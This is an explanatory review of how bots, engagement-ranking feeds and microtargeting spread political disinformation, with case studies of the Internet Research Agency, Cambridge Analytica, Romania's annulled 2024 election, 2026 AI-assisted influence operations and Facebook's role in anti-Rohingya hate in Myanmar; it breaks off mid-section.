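# Disinformation spread by bots and algorithms before generative AI: its effects on polarisation, hate speech and elections

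## How bots, ranking algorithms and targeted messages spread disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is false content whatever the intent, so a person who believes and shares a story that someone else invented as disinformation is spreading misinformation. From about 2014 to 2022, before text and image generators were widely used, most public worry about political falsehoods online was about the large social media platforms, mainly Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (renamed X in 2023), and the software that ran on them. Critics blamed that software for growing hostility between political camps, hate speech, violence and election results.

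Optimism about the internet's effect on democracy quickly gave way to worry. The *Journal of Democracy* ran an article called "Liberation Technology" in 2010 and one called "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?" in 2017, as noted in a research review by Tucker, Guess and colleagues, *Social Media, Political Polarization, and Political Disinformation* (2018). Woolley, in *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), writes that public alarm about automated accounts peaked in the spring of 2017, when former US officials testified to Congress about the Russian campaign around the 2016 election.

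Researchers define "disinformation" differently. Tucker and colleagues apply it to anything online that could mislead readers about politics, including honest mistakes and slanted news. A study using this broad definition will find much more disinformation than one that counts only deliberate fabrication. Many studies count links to low-credibility sources instead of judging individual posts. These sources are outlets that, according to raters, often publish false or misleading stories.

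The common phrase "bots and algorithms" covers tools that different people control. A bot is an automated account run by a propagandist. The platform runs the feed algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups chosen using personal data, usually as paid advertising, and the advertiser and the platform share control of it. These tools can be used together, but each can also be used without the others. A platform could delete every bot without changing its ranking, and bots promoted political messages on Twitter years before Twitter ranked its feed.

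### Automated accounts

A social bot is a social media account that passes as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. Definitions vary. Ferrara's *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) requires that software "predominantly" control the account, while the Social Science Research Council's *Automation*, another review, collects several competing definitions and warns that they make findings hard to compare. A troll account is run by a person who is paid or directed to work under a false identity. "Troll" can also mean someone who provokes others for fun or out of conviction, which causes some confusion. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a wider category that covers accounts working together while hiding who runs them, whether by hand or by software.

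Most bots of the period used very little of what would now be called AI. A typical bot was a short script that used the platform's application programming interface, a set of tools that lets a program post, follow and read as a user would. The script might search for a keyword every few minutes, repost whatever matched, and like every post by a listed politician. Building one took a skilled programmer in the late 2000s. By 2019, Ferrara reports, tutorials and ready-made tools let people who could not code build simple bots. Some bots were left nearly inactive for years to build up a plausible history, then became active around an election. Others crowded out information with irrelevant posts. In 2012, a network of Arabic-language bots flooded hashtags about the Syrian civil war with unrelated posts, which made news of the war harder to find.

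Some bots used machine learning to hold conversations, but they did it badly. Woolley found that even the most advanced bots had trouble with humour, sarcasm and emotion, so serious propagandists mixed automated posting with human writing. As late as 2019, Ferrara pointed to OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 as a new way to produce short posts that looked genuine.

Bots did offer volume. In Ferrara's data on the 2016 US election, people retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other people, but replied to bots much less. The comparison relies on software that estimates which accounts are bots and sometimes gets it wrong. Ferrara guessed that crude bots could not post anything worth answering. But they needed no conversational skill to repost other people's messages, and that was enough to spread much propaganda.

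### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed is chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first and no ranking. Twitter's feed worked almost entirely this way until 2016, though it also included those accounts' retweets. Such a feed can hold more posts than people will look at. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. When people see only the top third of a feed, the order of the posts determines most of what they see.

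In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how platforms took over the ordering of posts. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, used no machine learning. Engineers wrote a rule for how close a user was to the person posting, weighted each type of item (photos above text, for example), and lowered an item's priority as it aged. Machine learning soon replaced this formula. By 2018 Facebook was using engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them, and the other large platforms had adopted much the same design.

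1. A fast filter cuts the mass of available posts to a few hundred candidates.
2. For each candidate, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimate comes mostly from records of behaviour: how did similar users react to similar posts?
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have set by hand.
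4. It adds up the results to give the post a single score.
5. It sorts the candidates by score and then makes adjustments, for instance so that one prolific account does not fill the screen.

In symbols, with *P* for a predicted probability and *w* for a weight:

score = *w*(like) × *P*(like) + *w*(reply) × *P*(reply) + *w*(share) × *P*(share) + …

Twitter stated in 2023 that its version ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds per run. Nearly all the machine learning happens in the second step. People choose the weights, and an invented example shows how much they matter.

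Suppose a platform counts only likes, weighted at 1, and replies, weighted at 10. A calm post about a local budget has a 10% chance of getting a like from a given user and a 1% chance of getting a reply. A post attacking the other political side has a 6% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, because some readers will want to argue and others to join in.

- Calm post: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
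- Attack: 1 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.56

The attack ranks far higher, even though both posts draw 11 reactions for every 100 people who see them. With a reply weight of 1, the posts would tie at 0.11, and any higher weight puts the attack first. The platform's staff don't have to favour attacks for this to happen, and the score doesn't take into account whether either post is true. The percentages here are higher than real ones (according to Narayanan, a user on most platforms engages with under 1% of recommended posts), but dividing them all by ten wouldn't change the order.

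The formula can also favour the calm post. Suppose the platform adds a term for users who mark a post "not interested", with a weight of −50, and the model predicts that 1% of those who see the attack and 0.1% of those who see the calm post will do this. The attack's score falls to 0.06 and the calm post's to 0.15, so the calm post now ranks higher. Which posts an engagement-based ranking favours therefore depends on which reactions the platform counts and how heavily it weights them.

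Ranking weights have varied widely. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook redesigned its ranking after users began to comment, like and reshare less in 2017. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", was meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. It gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an emoji reaction, including the angry face, had five times the weight of a like. In 2019 Facebook found that its most viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this again helped divisive posts.

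In 2023, Twitter became the first large platform to publish the weights in its ranking algorithm. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early reading by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. X published new figures in August 2026, which Hutchinson (2026) summarised in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*.

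| Platform and date | Weights, counting a like as 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | reshare 30 | Narayanan |
| Facebook, early 2020 | reshare 1.5 | Narayanan |
| Twitter, 2023 | retweet 2, reply 54 | NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics |
| X, August 2026 | repost 2, reply 10, copying the link 40 | Hutchinson |

These numbers go out of date quickly. By early December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by the marketer Peter Mick, gave X's weight for a like as 0.708 instead of 0.5. The weights also can't be compared directly, because people like posts much more often than they reply to them. A reply therefore needs a larger weight to affect the score, and a high reply weight alone does not prove that a platform favours quarrels. X now predicts reactions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but by its own description the final step is still a weighted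 combination of those predictions.

The worked example assumed that people respond more to posts they object to. A recent study supports that, at least for X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and compared each person's ranked feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed. The study concerns X well after 2022, and a post can conflict with a user's values without being false, but the mechanism is the one the example relies on. The choice of what to count also matters. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found less angry and partisan content when its ranking used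 what people said they wanted to see.

### What a few bots can do to a ranked feed

An operator with a few dozen bots tries to get real users and the platform's software to spread the disinformation, because the bots have too few followers to reach millions of people directly.

Bots can boost a post by sharing it in the first minutes after it appears, when it has little history and each extra viewer counts. Chance also matters a great deal at that stage. Narayanan ran simulations in which identical users on an identical network, each resharing with a fixed probability, produced a large cascade in one run and a small one in the next. In another simulation, he lowered the chance that users would see a post. A 10% cut barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. A small boost could presumably carry a post over the same threshold, though for most posts it will achieve nothing.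 In MacronLeaks, a campaign to smear Emmanuel Macron just before the French presidential vote in May 2017, Ferrara found that bursts of bot posts often came slightly before bursts of human ones. The bots may have set off the human sharing, but the timing would look the same if they were simply quicker to react to the same event.

Operators also use likes, followers and comments from bots to make a candidate or a claim look widely supported, and people may believe the counts are genuine. Lists that depend on raw counts are the easiest to manipulate. The Social Science Research Council describes a study by Elmas and colleagues of attacks on Twitter's trending topics in Turkey, in which the attackers got their chosen keywords onto the list in 90% of cases. Some of the posts came from real people's accounts that had been hijacked without their owners noticing.

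Ranked feeds are harder to fool in this way because their weights multiply the predicted reaction of one viewer, not the number of likes a post already has, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's 2026 code, explains. A thousand fake likes therefore do not add a thousand like-weights to the score. They can work only indirectly, by adding false behaviour to the data from which the model learns, or by making the post look popular to real people, who then react to it. Outsiders cannot measure how far this went before 2022. Even Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the user data, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023).

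Bots also reply to well-known accounts. A bot can reply to a senator's post with a link, where thousands of people may see it. If the senator or a journalist reshares it, the story reaches people the bot could not have reached alone, and it no longer looks automated. Tucker and colleagues think it increasingly likely that a main goal of online propaganda is to steer attention towards some traditional news stories and away from others. If so, the number of people who see the bots themselves would be a poor measure of their influence.

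### Targeted messages

In microtargeting, a campaign divides voters into groups by age, place, interests or past behaviour, writes a message for each group, and pays a platform to deliver the messages. This does not require fake accounts or viral sharing. The same campaign might show one group an advertisement about immigration and tell another that voting is a waste of time. People outside a group may never see its message, so opponents and journalists have less chance to rebut it.

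Before 2022, people wrote the messages, and machine learning was used to select their audience. Advertisers did not fully control this selection, because the platform's delivery system also predicts who will respond. The Social Science Research Council cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that Facebook's advertising algorithms could steer an advertisement towards one gender or racial group based on its content. An advertiser could therefore reach a skewed audience without asking for one.

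The best-known case of targeted messaging is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and advertised its skill at persuading them. After the scandal broke in 2018, Facebook restricted access to its data. This protected users but made automated activity on Facebook much harder for outside researchers to study, which is partly why so much of the evidence on bots comes from Twitter.

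### From production to social outcome

For any of these tools to change an election or cause an attack, a series of things has to happen, and each can fail.

| Link | Example | Evidence that can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A paid writer invents a story about a candidate | Investigations, leaked documents, account takedowns |
| Spread | Bots and people share the story | Counts of posts and accounts |
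| Exposure | The story appears in users' feeds | Audits of feeds, records of what people saw |
| Belief | Some readers accept it, or come to dislike the candidate | Surveys and experiments |
| Behaviour | A reader changes her vote, stays at home or posts abuse | Voting records, platform logs, some experiments |
| Social outcome | The result changes, or violence rises | Comparisons of places and years, natural experiments |

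Exposure here means only that a post appeared in a person's feed, whether or not they read or believed it. The number of people exposed can be far larger than the number who change their vote. For example, suppose a false story appears in the feeds of a million voters. If one in ten reads it, one in twenty of those readers changes their view of the candidate, and one in ten of those changes their vote, the story has changed 500 votes. That is too few to affect most national elections, but enough to decide a very close one. A headline that reports only the million exposed does not show how many people read the story, changed their view or changed their vote.

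The chain is also simpler than reality. Tucker and colleagues draw arrows in both directions between polarisation and disinformation, since people who already despise the other side may be more willing to believe bad stories about it. They also include politicians and traditional media as separate factors, and deliberately draw no direct arrow from social media to the quality of democracy. Two years later, Woolley found that research demonstrating large effects of bots offline "remains slim".

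Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side, which researchers usually measure by asking people in surveys to rate each party from 0 to 100. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policies. Either can grow without the other. Hate speech attacks or dehumanises people for belonging to a group, though its exact definition varies across studies and laws.

### How researchers measure an effect

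A feed algorithm made someone more hostile if that person would have been less hostile over the same months with a different feed. Nobody can observe that alternative, which is called the counterfactual. Comparing heavy and light users of social media is a poor substitute, because people who are already angry may seek out political posts.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers randomly choose which volunteers receive a chronological feed and which keep the ranked one, the two groups will on average be alike in age, temperament, politics and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the feed or from chance. When researchers cannot assign people at random, they may find a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as an outage or a new law changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

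Platforms constantly run their own randomised tests to see which version of a feed keeps people coming back. Narayanan points out that these tests rest on the assumption that one user's treatment does not affect another's. If a ranking system makes a whole country's politics coarser, it also affects people in the comparison group, so the difference between the groups will understate the harm or fail to show it.

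If support for a candidate rises from 40% to 42%, it has increased by 2 percentage points, or 5 per cent. For ratings and attitude scales, researchers often use the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of an outcome across people. If ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 points, an experiment that lowers them by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

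Every estimate is also uncertain, because a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Its width matters as much as whether it includes zero. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 SD rules out all but a tiny average effect. An interval from −0.3 to 0.4 SD also includes zero, but it comes from a study too small to show whether the feed was harmless or damaging. Newspapers may report both results as "no effect".

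## What investigations of election interference found

Official inquiries can often establish who ran an account and what they were trying to do, which outside researchers usually have to infer. Prosecutors can obtain emails and bank records, regulators can seize computers, and platforms can see where an account's owner logs in from. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election.

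### The Internet Research Agency

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman with government catering contracts, paid for the IRA through his Concord companies. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted him, 12 other Russians, the IRA and two Concord companies, mainly for conspiring to defraud the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes a firm with hundreds of employees and separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. One department, the "translator project", focused on the United States. It existed by April 2014 and had more than 80 staff by July 2016.

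None of the defendants stood trial, and prosecutors dropped the case against the Concord companies in 2020. The evidence is still strong, because the Mueller report, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 account of the special counsel's inquiry into Russian interference, draws on the IRA's own emails, manuals and staff reports. Robert Mueller's office issued more than 2,800 subpoenas, executed nearly 500 search warrants and interviewed about 500 witnesses, though its inquiry went well beyond the IRA. In a strategy document of May 2014, IRA staff said their goal was to spread "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". By February 2016 they had orders to criticise Hillary Clinton at every opportunity and to support Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

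On 29 May 2016 the IRA used one of its accounts to persuade an American to stand in front of the White House with a sign reading "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". It told the American that the boss was "our funder". Prigozhin turned 55 three days later. In 2023, after years of denials, he said that he had founded and run the IRA.

There is less public evidence about who gave Prigozhin his orders. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) that the IRA had acted at the Kremlin's direction. The committee cited Prigozhin's closeness to President Vladimir Putin and the match between the IRA's work and other Russian operations, but officials blacked out long passages of the supporting text before publication.

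The Senate committee put the IRA's costs at about $1.25 million a month. In the indictment, that figure is the budget of Project Lakhta, a larger set of operations that also targeted Russians and people in several other countries, so the American share was smaller. Very little of the money went on advertising. Facebook found that the IRA had spent about $100,000 over two years on roughly 3,500 advertisements. The senators thought early press coverage had overemphasised the advertisements, since the IRA also put out some 61,500 ordinary Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, which cost nothing to publish.

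People wrote much of the IRA's material. The Senate committee collected descriptions of the work that former employees had given to reporters. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts each shift. According to leaked documents from 2014, each worker had to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. The English-language writers, the most prestigious group, earned up to about 65,000 roubles a month, then roughly $1,000. They worked shifts timed to American time zones, kept lists of US holidays, and avoided writing about Russia or Putin because Americans rarely discuss them. In June 2014 two employees toured at least nine US states to gather material. Two years later a Texas activist who mistook an IRA employee for an American advised focusing on "purple states" that either party could win.

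According to the Mueller report, the IRA's Twitter staff posted by hand as invented Americans and used a separate network of automated accounts to amplify existing posts. Twitter (2018) counted 3,841 accounts linked to the IRA, which posted about 176,000 tweets in the period it examined. Of these tweets, 8.4%, or just under 15,000, concerned the election. Twitter also counted 50,258 automated accounts that had some link to Russia and tweeted about the election, or 0.016% of all accounts on the platform, but it did not tie all of them to the IRA.

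Platforms attribute accounts partly from technical signals, which can be misleading. Twitter later decided that 228 of the 3,841 accounts it had attributed to the IRA were more likely Venezuelan, leaving about 3,600.

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) mentioned race far more often than it mentioned the presidential candidates. In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the security company New Knowledge analysed data that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company had given the Senate committee. Trump's or Clinton's name appeared in about 6% of the IRA's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts. About two-thirds of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and "Blacktivist", one of its pages for Black Americans, drew 11.2 million reactions, comments and shares. After election day, the IRA's activity rose by 59% on Facebook and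 238% on Instagram. This fits an operation meant to set Americans against one another whoever won. The senators warned against inferring intent from such counts, though, because IRA staff posted a great deal of harmless material to make their fake personas believable.

### What the reach figures count

In the autumn of 2017 Facebook told Congress that IRA content might have reached 126 million people between January 2015 and August 2017, a period that includes nine months after the election. The Mueller report quotes Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, explaining the figure. Facebook had delivered posts from IRA pages directly to the feeds of about 29 million people. It estimated that the rest could have received them because a friend liked, shared or followed something. The total included anyone who might have received at least one item.

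Stretch acknowledged that many of the 126 million may never have seen the posts, according to *Russia posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS. Some would not have logged in at the right time, and others would have scrolled past. He also told Congress that IRA posts made up about one in 23,000 items in American feeds. Someone who scrolls through 200 items a day would, on average, come across one IRA post every 115 days, though followers of IRA pages would have seen many more than most people.

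The best-known Twitter figure is 288 million views, which Twitter's lawyers gave to Congress in 2017. It covers election tweets from automated accounts linked to Russia, but not from the accounts the IRA ran by hand. It counts every time a tweet was displayed, so the number of people who saw the tweets could be much smaller. Twitter put these views at about a third of one per cent of all views of election tweets in autumn 2016.

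The official figures may also be incomplete. Facebook gave no audience estimate for Instagram, where the IRA posted more often than on Facebook. The senators relied largely on the companies to identify Russian accounts and accepted that nobody knew the full extent of the activity.

Reach is an especially poor measure of changed votes when the audience already agrees with the posts. More than 200,000 people followed the IRA's "Being Patriotic" page, and presumably most of them already agreed with its politics when they found it. A post that tells readers what they already believe can collect thousands of likes without changing any votes. The IRA's managers don't seem to have had a better measure. Their staff reported likes, shares and audience sizes every week, and the managers took the totals to meetings with Prigozhin.

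A few Americans signed petitions, taught self-defence classes and helped to organise rallies at the request of people running IRA accounts. Mueller's investigators found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with the IRA. These episodes show that the IRA could direct some people's behaviour from St Petersburg on a small scale, but they don't show that anyone voted differently.

In its January 2017 assessment, the US Intelligence Community said it had made no judgement about whether Russian interference affected the election result, since its job is to study foreign actors. The effect of the IRA's posts would have been hard to isolate in any case, because Russian military intelligence was releasing hacked material during the same campaign. Later researchers approached the question by comparing the attitudes of people who saw more of the IRA's tweets with those of people who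 saw fewer.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, who supplied it through his own company. In 2014 he paid a few hundred thousand people to take a personality quiz and log in through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about a user's friends without asking those friends. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* gives the total as 87 million people, most of them American. An average of around 300 friends per quiz-taker was enough to reach that number.

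The quiz results showed which personality traits went with which Facebook "likes". An analyst could use that pattern to estimate the personality of a quiz-taker's friend who had never taken the quiz, and a campaign could in principle send anxious people one message and sociable people another. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted in 2016 of holding four or five thousand pieces of data on every American adult. Experimenters have tested whether matching messages to personality persuades people.

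Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began looking into political uses of data in May 2017, before the scandal broke. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) lists 30 organisations as its main focus, including parties, platforms and data brokers. With a warrant, ICO officers took computers, servers and hundreds of thousands of documents from Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL.

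The information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, gave her final conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). She found that Nix's business was more ordinary than he had advertised. Its analysts had bought large amounts of commercial data on American voters, combined them with Kogan's data, and built their models mostly with standard tools. Nix's claims about the quantity of data seemed exaggerated to her. Some of the staff had doubted the accuracy of the work and worried about what their bosses were saying in public. City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* reports that she found nothing to change her view that the firms "were not involved in the EU referendum campaign" of 2016, although SCL had made some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

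Some newspapers went too far in reporting this as an acquittal. According to the law firm Wiggin, Denham said she would have looked to act against Cambridge Analytica's data practices if it had stayed in business. She fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and also fined the pro-Brexit campaigns Vote Leave and Leave.EU. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

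In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had pursued the case objected that the letter answered only a narrow set of questions. He pointed out that Denham had not addressed a recent Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's efforts to deter Black Americans from voting in 2016. In a UK Parliament hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan read out a complaint by the US Senate Intelligence Committee that it had been unable to get the firm's communications because British authorities had already seized them.

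Denham's evidence is good on what the firm had and how it worked. It is strong evidence against the idea that the firm had a secret technique for steering voters at will. It does not show how the advertisements affected the people who received them. Denham's office did not try to measure that, since a regulator of personal data has no reason to.

### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a suspect election result should stand. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had built his following on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified papers from the security services.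 On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

In those papers the domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until those two weeks. Organisers had recruited influencers and given them instructions, and one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. His videos lacked the label that Romanian law requires on election material. The officials thought the methods were typical of a state and similar to Russian ones, but the papers contained no public proof that Russia had run the accounts.

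In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that the authorities had likened to a Russian operation. The influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. Who organised the commenters remained in dispute. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, blamed a Russian hybrid campaign and announced charges against Georgescu, who denied wrongdoing.

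Romania's law on presidential elections allows the court to annul a vote for fraud that changed the winner or changed which candidates reached the runoff. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu, so manipulation would have had to win him hundreds of thousands of votes to put him in the runoff. But Ciolacu missed the runoff by only 2,740 votes. If Georgescu's TikTok campaign drew a few thousand more voters from Ciolacu than from Elena Lasconi, who came second, it could have determined whom he faced there.

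The judges relied on their general constitutional duty to see that presidential elections follow the rules, without making either calculation. They held that hidden funding and the undisclosed use of digital tools had denied voters accurate information and candidates an equal chance. That reasoning requires proof of serious breaches, but not of how many people changed their minds. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded with general guidance for courts. It wrote that a court should annul an election only when irregularities may have affected the outcome, should name the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

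The new election in May 2025 does not show how Romanians would have voted in November 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because officials had barred Georgescu from standing. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat a different far-right candidate.

### Operations and advertising after generative AI

The IRA had to find and train staff who could write convincing English and follow American quarrels. Text generators now do much of that work. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation built around seven invented journalists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that the operators used ChatGPT to create the journalists' identities and write their copy. They placed almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. These outlets already had readers, so the operators did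 not have to spend time building an audience.

OpenAI described a Russian operation at the same time. "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (The Record, October 2026) reports that the operation ran a sham research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Russians used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, and a few of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. By contrast, hardly anyone seemed to notice the AI-written comments that the Iranians posted on social media. The claims that spread did so through newspapers and official responses, much as Tucker and colleagues would have expected.

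An AI company can see what operators ask its chatbot to write, which gives investigators a record of intent comparable to the IRA's internal papers. It cannot see operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so its disclosures will miss some operations.

American campaigns openly paid for much of the AI-made election material of 2026, so no investigation was needed to uncover it. Researchers at Wesleyan University counted more than 200 midterm campaign advertisements that used AI, with spending of over $137 million (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*). Republican candidates and allied groups produced more than 80% of them. One showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him "don't say affordable". She had not said this, and the advertisement carried no notice that AI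 had made it.

The total is more than a thousand times what the IRA spent on Facebook advertisements. But it includes every advertisement in which the researchers found AI, whether or not the advertisement was deceptive. The figure dates from mid-October, before the vote, and measures only spending.

Campaigns and foreign operators can both make such images with ordinary tools. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked popular AI products for false election pictures, video and audio. Every product made something convincing, including an invented scene of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. The chatbots did better with text, consistently declining to endorse false claims about rigged elections. The tests did not measure how many people have made or believed such fakes.

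Future investigators of foreign campaigns may have less information. After 2016 the US government built a system for sharing information about election threats with state officials and companies. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that much of this system had disappeared in the previous year and a half, and that many election officials no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help. A drop in reported operations could therefore mean either that there were fewer operations or that fewer people were looking for them.

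Investigators can prove who ran an influence operation and what they intended, often from the operators' own files, and can roughly estimate its scale. But those files don't show whether the operation changed any votes, so researchers have to study voters to find out. The IRA's managers had likes and shares to show Prigozhin, and Nix had the claims he made to sell his services. Both had reason to make their work sound powerful, as did the politicians and journalists who warned about it.

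## What investigations of online hate before mass violence found

Massacres leave witnesses and burned houses, so investigators can document them more easily than individual votes, which are secret. In Myanmar, UN investigators documented both a hate campaign on Facebook and the mass violence that accompanied it. They found it much harder to determine how far the campaign had caused the violence.

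The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of largely Buddhist Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security and military posts there. The army responded by attacking Rohingya villages across northern Rakhine. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), the security forces killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned down hundreds of villages. More than 702,000 people, over 80% of the Rohingya living in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh.

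### Facebook's place in Myanmar

About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Most had come online only a few years earlier, when mobile service suddenly became affordable. A UN fact-finding mission investigating abuses in the country wrote in its September 2018 report to the Human Rights Council that for most users "Facebook is the Internet".

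The mission listed more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya, and called them a small sample. Some belonged to popular figures. Tun Lwin, a meteorologist with over 1.5 million followers, urged people to unite against a "common enemy" and secure the country's "west gate". His post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and some commenters called for the "eradication" of the Rohingya. The monk Wirathu, a leading voice of the Buddhist nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha, said in 2016 that without the internet few people would have known his opinions.

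Facebook had very few people who could read posts in Burmese. In mid-2014 its only Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar worked in Dublin. When someone on Facebook branded a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly helping the UN mission's inquiry, commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. The company removed it weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

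### The military's covert pages

In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Myanmar's army had run a secret propaganda operation on Facebook. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign* summarises the story, which relied on five people who asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety. They said hundreds of military personnel worked in shifts at bases near the capital. The personnel set up troll accounts, along with pages that appeared to be about news or celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online.

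Stronger evidence came six years later from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that prepares evidence for criminal trials. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) covers the activity of 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. Facebook removed all of them in August 2018, 37 of them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The pages often had the same creators or administrators and often posted from the same internet addresses. Dawn reports that the military used these addresses. Identical material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes. The investigators found thousands of posts containing hate speech, and concluded that the army was promoting it while soldiers were burning villages.

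This evidence is as strong as the evidence against Russia's Internet Research Agency, and like that agency, the army relied mainly on people writing under false identities. But the IIMM studied only pages that Facebook had already detected, so its findings cannot show how much of the country's anti-Rohingya material came from the army rather than from monks, politicians and ordinary users.

### Three verdicts on Facebook

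The UN mission's language became more cautious during 2018. In March, Time reported that its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had spoken of social media's "determining role". In September the mission called that role "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate. It also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence and discrimination, and regretted that the company could not provide figures for Myanmar. In a longer companion document, the mission said it had "no doubt" that hate speech had increased tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. It thought the link between hate speech and real-world acts was "more than circumstantial", but did not estimate the size of the effect.

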